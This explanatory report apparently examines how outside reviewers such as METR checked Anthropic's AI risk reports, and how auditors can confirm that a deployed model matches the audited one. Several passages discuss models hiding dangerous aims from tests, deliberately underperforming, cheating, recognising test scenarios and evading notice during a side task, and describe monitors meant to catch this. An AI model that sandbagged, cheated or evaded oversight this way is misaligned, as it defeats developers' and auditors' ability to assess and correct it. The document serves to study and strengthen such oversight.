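For the pilot review of October 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and on calls. METR asked, for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

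METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so bad intentions would show in its written reasoning. METR's main objection was that the model might act on bad intentions "instinctively", without needing to write anything down. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, and the objection only slightly lowered its confidence.

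Some of METR's smaller objections required only careful reading. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of its limited ability. METR replied that this is barely evidence about whether a model can carry out a complicated plan. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then trust it with less. METR pointed out that a model might do so to mislead researchers about the longer trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

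Anthropic had removed fairly short passages about its training methods, data filtering, research and the differences between its models. METR thought the redactions reasonable, but found that two of them mattered to its conclusions. One covered how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and the other covered how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic mentioned in the public report that it had shared this information with METR. This told readers that part of the argument depended on information they couldn't check.

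Anthropic corrected the report. It also said that the exercise, which included its internal critique, had led it to revise its ideas about how models might cause harm and to change some of its training.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk argument for Opus 4.6. Anthropic again provided the unredacted text and an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

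METR's grades for the individual claims are more revealing than its overall verdict. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's tests found no evidence of dangerous aims, but it is "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from those tests. Models can often tell when a scenario is invented, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR therefore thought the test results proved less than Anthropic believed.

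Two of Anthropic's private answers show what a reviewer can learn by asking questions. Anthropic had used an automatic scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had checked by hand that the unscanned tasks didn't look any worse than the others, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

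Anthropic also admitted to problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than its published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught. This seems right, because an error that overstates a model's ability to avoid notice is still evidence about how carefully people checked the work.

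The public version had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would also have listed "operational security" as a reason for the public safety redaction. None of the redacted text had much influence on METR's conclusions, but METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

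Anthropic had listed the assumptions that had to remain true for its argument to cover later models. METR also wanted the list to include the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. A developer with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage, so Anthropic's argument could fail even if its own safeguards stayed the same.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions. METR recommends reading its review of the original. The revised report alone doesn't show how much the argument had to be corrected.

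### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

The next review centred on METR's objection from March that the main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic's staff. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used the same survey to argue that the model posed very little risk by automating research and development. An AI that could do research without people might speed up the development of AI or weapons.

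Anthropic had tests for this kind of ability, but models had begun to score near the top of most of them, so the tests could no longer rule it out, and the company asked 16 employees instead. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed the model met the threshold.

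| | "Unlikely" (below 50%) | A higher-risk answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic questioned the five | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised the result | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue and suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50%.

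One answer out of 16 changes the arithmetic very little. It does change the word "none", which told readers that the staff were unanimous.

The lowest option on the form was a much bigger problem because it covered any chance from 0 to 50%. If all 16 employees had believed the model had a 40% chance of replacing a researcher within three months, Anthropic could have published the same sentence, and few people would call a 40% chance very unlikely. METR proposed an option for "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage. It counted the small sample as only a minor issue, which makes sense, since a thousand answers on the same form would not have narrowed the 0 to 50% range.

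The wording may also have influenced people's answers. Anthropic called the survey one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model required a stricter safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Staff questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But rechecking only the alarming answers tends to reduce their number, just as rechecking only the failures in a refusal test tends to reduce the number of failures.

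METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys. In a randomised trial in 2025, it gave experienced programmers AI tools for only some of their tasks. They took 19% longer with the tools, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, but believed the tools had made them faster. If people misjudge how AI has just affected their own work, they probably can't predict well what a new model could do in three months with better tools.

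Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other kinds of research, reasoning that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate the others either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. It also objected that a model could be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate dramatically.

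METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because it had tested the model itself and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was right. But for later models, it matters that the same survey, with the same lowest option, could have produced the same reassurance about a much more capable model.

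The review took just over seven weeks. METR received confidential material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered the finished text on 27 April. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the text but did neither. METR was free to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR again wrote two versions, one for the report as it stood and one for the changes it expected. The second version dropped one significant and one minor issue, because METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, but kept the objections to the survey's design. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

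### Low risk, but perhaps past the warning line

The review of 20 October 2026 covered misalignment risk, which Anthropic had just raised from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, subject to a veto that the company did not use. A reviewer in that position can find a bad inference but will rarely find a false premise that the company believes. For example, Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident in the original transcripts, and nobody could have found it by rereading the company's account of the first three.

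METR had access to far more information for the two documents it published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR could examine data on training and computing power, see the results of unreleased models and interview staff.

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI's contribution to its research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Anthropic had changed the threshold since its February report, which matters when comparing the August statement with earlier ones.

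METR plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before. On Anthropic's own index of tests, progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that progress overall was about twice as fast, but thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only public scores would have missed some of the acceleration.

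A threshold of two falls inside both of METR's ranges, so the scores can't be used to tell which side of it Anthropic is on. The cause of the speed-up also matters. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. By the simplest calculation, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives AI alone a speed-up of about 1.7, which is below two but well within the margin of error. Cotra, who works at METR and was commenting on her colleagues' report, thinks the threshold has probably been crossed already, according to thezvi.

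These measurements describe Anthropic in October, while the review of the risk report covers the models it had on 15 July. METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Research that moves twice as fast does not by itself cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mostly as an assistant. The disagreement over the threshold still matters in practice, because if the models had crossed it in July, stronger security and monitoring were already due, however low the risk was that month. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

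METR was as skeptical of surveys as it had been in May, although this time the results were alarming rather than reassuring. In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

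Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that some of the gaps were hard even to describe without revealing what was removed. According to Rodriguez, most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is missing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence. Another expert who saw it might well have reached a different number.

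Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He promised Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy, and new security measures. He did not say whether Anthropic now thought it had crossed the threshold.

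### Other developers and other risks

METR has not published a comparable series on any other developer's risk reports. Its work with OpenAI has mostly taken other forms, such as testing GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR worried that the test results might be misleading, for example because the model was deliberately underperforming. It used an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that this was unlikely, though it also found many cases of cheating.

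METR also sent OpenAI an assurance checklist, the forerunner of the one it used in the Anthropic pilot. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist is an easy way to learn about training that no outsider observed, and a company takes a greater risk by giving a false answer in writing than by staying silent. But the answers are still the company's own claims, and in the Anthropic pilot they turned out to be wrong on one point.

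According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR also contributed to OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss-120b and published a summary of its input. OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download, so it can't recall them or force users to keep a filter on. Objections are therefore most useful before release. A reviewer who comments while the work is under way may be able to get a test changed, which is hard once the report is finished, but the reviewer then shares some responsibility for the assessment.

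Reviewing claims about chemical and biological weapons takes different expertise. METR did not review the two sections on them in Anthropic's February report, saying that it lacked the relevant knowledge. SecureBio did a pilot review of that report before reviewing the August one. The February rating for these weapons depended on a mistake about the safeguards, which had the classifier gap that Anthropic itself later discovered. A biologist checking whether a model's answers would help somebody make a pathogen could easily miss that kind of mistake, which is a good reason to have several kinds of reviewer look at one report.

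METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which confidential information METR could use in the public report. Because METR studied whole companies rather than single releases, it could include models that only employees use.

METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies had affected this work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. Leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is worse for the public, because an industry-wide verdict can conceal one company's poor monitoring.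 METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules about disclosure next time.

### What the agreement is worth

In all five reviews, METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. The verdicts alone don't show whether Anthropic was right each time or METR was too lenient with a company whose cooperation it needs.

METR's objections are better evidence of its independence. It said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, that an entire argument was inadequate, and that a warning threshold might have been crossed without Anthropic recognising it. It published the first two objections while Anthropic still held a veto. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have been gentler. However, Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny, and a developer with more to hide can decline it.

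The reviews have improved Anthropic's arguments more than they have changed its conclusions. Anthropic corrected statements, explained missing information and dropped weak points, but METR never called for a different overall rating. Two of the ratings rose in August because of the cybersecurity incidents and the classifier gap. No reviewer of a risk report had flagged either problem, since reviewers were checking Anthropic's arguments and Anthropic didn't yet know the relevant facts.

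The level of access seems to affect what a reviewer can challenge. METR mostly found fault with Anthropic's reasoning when it had the report and some written answers, but 11 weeks of internal data allowed it to produce its own measurement and disagree with Anthropic about a matter of fact. This is one case, and METR still relied on data that Anthropic had supplied. But it had the scores themselves, including those for unreleased models, so it didn't have to accept the company's summary.

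METR's reliance on uneventful public use is more worrying. Such use helped justify the verdicts in both March and May, and relying on it was reasonable for a model that millions of people could try. But a developer has no such evidence when it is deciding whether to release a model, or when it keeps a model for its own researchers. In November, METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. A few months without incident would also prove little about a model that did slightly poor safety research, since the damage might take years to show.

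Developers could make their risk arguments easier to check by committing to testable predictions in advance. In March METR complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If a developer named 50 long tasks it expected its next model to fail, a reviewer could test the model on them before release and count how many of the predictions were wrong.

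## Whether the system that was checked is the system in use

An auditor may establish that a model with its filters on gives harmful answers to about 0.8% of dangerous requests. Customers can rely on this figure only if the developer gives them the same model with the same filters. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company.

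### How a correct audit can mislead

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when auditors examine a developer's best-known system and readers assume that it represents the developer's other systems. For example, an audit of a public chatbot would provide no information about customised weights that the developer had sent to a customer-controlled data centre.

"Configuration drift" occurs when the developer changes part of the system other than the model after the audit. For example, a developer that swaps in a different safety classifier can still truthfully say that the model hasn't changed, even though the system's refusal rate may have changed.

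Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help cause harm as part of an agent that uses tools over a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

A company may secure its product well but have weak security elsewhere, such as where it stores its model weights or internal code. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

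Technical methods help most with configuration drift. They can tie a result to a particular system or show that two systems differ, but somebody first has to know that the system exists. Four methods are available:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Weights, filters, system prompt and settings | A short fingerprint of each file | That the servers run those files |
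| Output comparison | Answers from two services to similar prompts | Evidence that they differ, or no such evidence | That the reference answers came from the audited system, and that the provider did not recognise the test |
| Secure hardware | The encrypted model, test and code | A score, with a signed record of what produced it | The chip maker and the approved code |
| Cryptographic proof | Fixed weights and a prompt | An answer or score, with proof that those weights produced it | The mathematics and software of the proof, and that customers get the same system |

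### Fingerprinting the files

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file with very little computation. Changing a single digit of the weights changes the string completely. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string, and the chance of an accidental match is negligible. An auditor can record the hash during the test and ask for it again six months later.

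A hash of the weights alone would not detect most configuration drift, so the auditor also needs to fingerprint the settings. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes one published identifier that covers the weights, their number format, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each next word, without revealing any of them.

A dishonest developer could keep a copy of the audited file, report its hash every six months and run a different model. Hash checks are also too strict for some purposes. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save money, and this changes the hash even if it barely changes the answers.

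### Comparing the answers

An outsider who can't inspect the servers can still study the text they return. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might substitute for the advertised model, deliberately or by mistake: a smaller model, a quantised copy, a version with extra training, or a model from another family.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The checker sends the same set of prompts to a trusted copy and to the service under test, several times each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the checker counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. The distance between the two systems is then:

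distance = average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the tested sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions, two from the service also match at 12, and an answer from the copy and one from the service match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas identical systems would give a distance near zero. To see whether chance could explain the 6, the checker can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two samples and recalculate the distance.

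Gao and colleagues tried this test on five models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (individual weights). With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantised (lower-precision) or watermarked versions, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect the mildest loss of precision. In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

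A different distribution of answers doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because honest providers choose their own randomness settings and system prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an audit flagged 78% of real model substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but also 61% of changes in the same model's reasoning effort. Those last flags are false alarms in a check for fraud, but they might be useful to a safety auditor, since a model that reasons less may also refuse less reliably.

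*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that is meant to allow for legitimate differences in how a model is configured. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The checker compares that count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model.

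The company tested 26 apparently honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. When a smaller Gemma model answered 10% of ordinary user requests in place of Gemma-4-31B, the test always detected the substitution. When an older Qwen release from an outside provider replaced Qwen3.8 for 10% of requests, the test detected it 69% of the time. But when the same older release came from its developer's own platform, the test never detected it at 10% of requests and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

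That last result is the most worrying for safety, because a developer that makes a safety finding obsolete will often do so with a close relative of the audited model, whereas a fraudulent provider may substitute a completely different one. Other tests may do better. Gao and colleagues detected a small amount of extra training on an 8-billion-parameter model more than half the time. However, *API-TAIL* reports that their test had no power against 10% substitution once it had to tolerate the same honest differences. TokenRhythm adapted and ran the competing test itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

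*API-TAIL*'s method requires the weights of the advertised model, which few outsiders have for a closed model. Gao and colleagues' method requires only trusted answers, so an auditor could collect some during the audit and compare them with the public service's answers every week. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at their second assurance level to develop statistical signatures of this kind. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a shared random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices) makes the answers nearly predictable, so an auditor with both the seed and the weights can do better.

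The provider may also recognise the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors therefore need to use requests and accounts that look ordinary.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs inside. The chip also signs a record of the software the enclave loaded, a process called attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this record includes a fresh number from the person checking it, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.

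Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the test and releases a single score.
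4. The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that its weights match the logged hash. It attaches a signed statement to each answer.

A signed score shows only that certain weights once received it. The fifth step links the score to the system in use, but this works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves.

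Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that they had to quantise (compress) to fit in the enclave. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. A refusal test with 2,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take almost four days in the enclave and about 50 minutes on the GPU. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so an auditor couldn't assume the two would have the same refusal rate.

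Newer hardware removes some of these limits. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold, but at the time an enclave could not span several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that allow this and encrypt the links between the GPUs.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, Brundage's organisation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated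 the test. This was progress from OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019.

According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each side reviews and approves the other's code before such a test, though parts of the code may be redacted. The review is essential because a malicious test program could copy the weights into its results. If the two programs need to work closely together, each side can first give the other a mock model or mock test to develop against.

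Everyone still has to trust the chip maker. In the Google pilot, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to keep Google from reading the data. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the weights or the test. Song adds that these protocols depend on particular GPUs and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that tests on one kind of chip and serves customers from another would need some other way to show that both run the same system.

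### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied the idea to benchmark scores. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and then proves that a model with that hash earned a certain score. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but the proof takes far more computation than the test itself, and the amount grows steeply with model size.

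Proving a run of a model has quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a 32-billion-parameter model and a text of 4,096 tokens. This costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that rate, a test with 2,000 requests of the same length would cost about $128 and take one GPU about two days. That is affordable for an audit, though the same rate would be expensive for a chatbot.

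Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Ten such refusal tests would produce that many. Anthropic's FlashProve system does hide the weights. Solberg describes it proving results from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, on one GPU at about 111 tokens a second. By default, though, each of its proofs checks only one token of an answer.

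Both systems also prove results for a copy of the model that uses integer arithmetic, because ordinary servers round their calculations in ways that can vary from run to run. Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%, but a refusal rate proved for the copy might still be wrong for the original. The developer could solve this by serving the copy to customers, if it accepted the loss of accuracy.

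Song avoids the copy by checking random samples of the original calculation within set tolerances. At the default settings, just under half of the calculation or half of the tokens could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. Lowering the limit to 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Song designed the method to catch providers that save money on computing, and says it doesn't protect against small changes to the output. This is a serious gap for safety claims, since a few words at the start of an answer can determine whether a model refuses.

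These proofs do not improve the test itself. If an AI grader marks the answers, somebody also has to prove or recheck the grading. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that committed weights produce a claimed value on chosen text, but an auditor still has to decide whether that value measures safety.

### When a finding should expire

By the time METR finished reviewing Anthropic's February report, the company already had a more capable model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to specify in advance which changes to the model version, safety settings or means of access would require another review. After such a change, the finding should lose its status or carry a warning until someone reviews it.

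For the refusal rate, the rules might look like this:

| What changes | What should happen to the finding |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | It lapses, and the auditor repeats the full test |
| The developer quantises the weights | It carries a warning until the auditor compares the two versions |
| The developer replaces or relaxes a filter | The figure for the product lapses, but the figure for the model alone stands |
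| The developer sends some users to another model | It lapses for those users |
| The developer adds tools or builds an agent | It still covers plain conversations, but the agent needs its own test |
| Somebody publishes a new jailbreak | It remains true of the old requests, and the auditor tests the new attack |

Rules this strict could be impractical for a company that changes its settings every day. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of a material change. A quick retest after each small change would help detect only large effects. If the auditor finds no failures in 200 independent repeat requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The retest would probably reveal that a filter had stopped working, but it could easily miss a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

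Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and general security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing things such as settings and the behaviour of the public service. In practice, the developer's servers could report the hashes of their weights and settings at startup, and any unexpected hash would trigger a warning on the finding and an alert to the auditor. The developer would also tell the auditor about planned changes in advance.

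Output tests can provide a second check on those reports, but frequent testing produces false alarms. Even if the system never changes, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone withdraws the finding.

Monitoring for changes can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' platforms. The first audit therefore has to check every route to the model before monitoring begins.

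## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how a certificate is issued

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the arrangements an organisation makes to manage its work on AI. For example, a developer can list every route to its models, put the right filters on each and still have a gap six months later, because staff leave, settings change and somebody opens a new route. It therefore needs a person responsible for the list, a date for the next check and a record of the last one.

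The standard came out on 18 December 2023 and is 51 pages long, according to IEC (2023). ISO/IEC (2023) wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. A bank that bought a chatbot can therefore hold the same kind of certificate as the company that trained the model behind it. European standards bodies adopted the text in 2026, according to the catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026).

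### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 1 to 3 cover the standard's purpose, references and definitions. The requirements start at clause 4:

| Clause | Subject | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Work out its role, whose expectations matter and what the system will cover |
| 5 | Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and give people responsibility and authority |
| 6 | Planning | Plan how to assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives and plan changes |
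| 7 | Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control |
| 8 | Operation | Carry out the plans, including the assessments |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have management review the findings |
| 10 | Improvement | Correct what went wrong and keep improving |

The clauses follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 mostly cover planning and preparation, clause 8 covers carrying out the plans, clause 9 covers checking, and clause 10 covers acting on what the checks found. Some subjects therefore appear twice. For example, the organisation plans its assessment of an AI system's impacts under clause 6.1.4 and carries it out under clause 8.4.

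A setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's classifiers on its contractors' platforms. The cycle should lead a developer to identify unfiltered traffic as a risk and make somebody responsible for the filters on every route. Its internal auditors would later check the settings on each route. If they found a filter switched off, the developer would have to turn it back on and also find out how the setting had reached outside contractors, because ISO/IEC defines corrective action as removing the cause of a problem and preventing it from happening again.

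ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and much of its wording with other ISO management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company that already has a 27001 system can reuse its internal audits, document control and management reviews, and have both systems audited together.

Under clause 4.3, the organisation decides what its AI management system covers. It has to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and document the scope. If the system covers only part of a company, "organisation" in the standard means only that part, and "top management" means the people who run that part. The managers of a cloud division can therefore meet the leadership requirements without involving the company's chief executive.

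The standard rarely specifies which issues an organisation must consider, although clause 4.1 requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is relevant. A developer mostly has to work out for itself which dangers its models pose, and the auditor then examines how it did so.

### Risks, impacts and 38 controls

ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the effect can be good or bad. Under this broad definition, the risks for a company that sells a chatbot include an attacker getting a recipe for a nerve agent, a regulator imposing a fine, and customers leaving because the model refuses too many requests.

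The separate impact assessment concerns people outside the company. In this formal, documented process, the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects on individuals, groups and societies. In the same example, the company would have to consider the people a weapon might injure, and perhaps also the chemistry students whose harmless questions the model refuses.

The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk. A control can be a filter, a policy, a training course or a rule that two people must approve a release. ISO/IEC warns in a note to the definition that controls may not always have the intended effect. The classifiers that did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example.

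Annex A contains 38 controls under nine broad objectives:

| Area | Controls | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documenting the computing power and tools behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
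| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Telling users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Settling who is responsible for what |

An organisation chooses which of the listed controls to apply by comparing them with its own risks, and it can add controls of its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one. For example, a company that only buys finished models might leave out the control on preparing training data, though this would be hard to justify for a company that trains models.

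Two companies can therefore hold certificates under the same standard and apply different controls. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, Google Cloud tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls" and describes it as a framework and a checklist. The statement of applicability must reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the measures it has taken against each. This makes it more informative than the certificate, and a customer who can obtain only one extra document should ask for it.

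### Working through the control on verification and validation

Among the life cycle controls, A.6.2.4 is the closest to the refusal tests and metric checks that outside reviewers perform. Under this control, the organisation defines and documents its measures for verifying and validating an AI system, and specifies when and on what criteria it will use them. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Annex B contains guidance on each control, and its suggestions for this one include documenting test methods, the choice of test data, acceptable error rates and release criteria.

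Suppose the developer of the refusal test writes this procedure. Before every release, safety staff send the model 2,000 dangerous requests, with its production filters on. The model must refuse at least 99% of them. If it doesn't, only the head of safety can approve the release, and they must record their reasons.

The auditor would read the procedure, choose a few releases from the past year and ask for the records of each:

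- the version of the procedure that applied on the day of the test;
- the reason staff thought the requests resembled real misuse;
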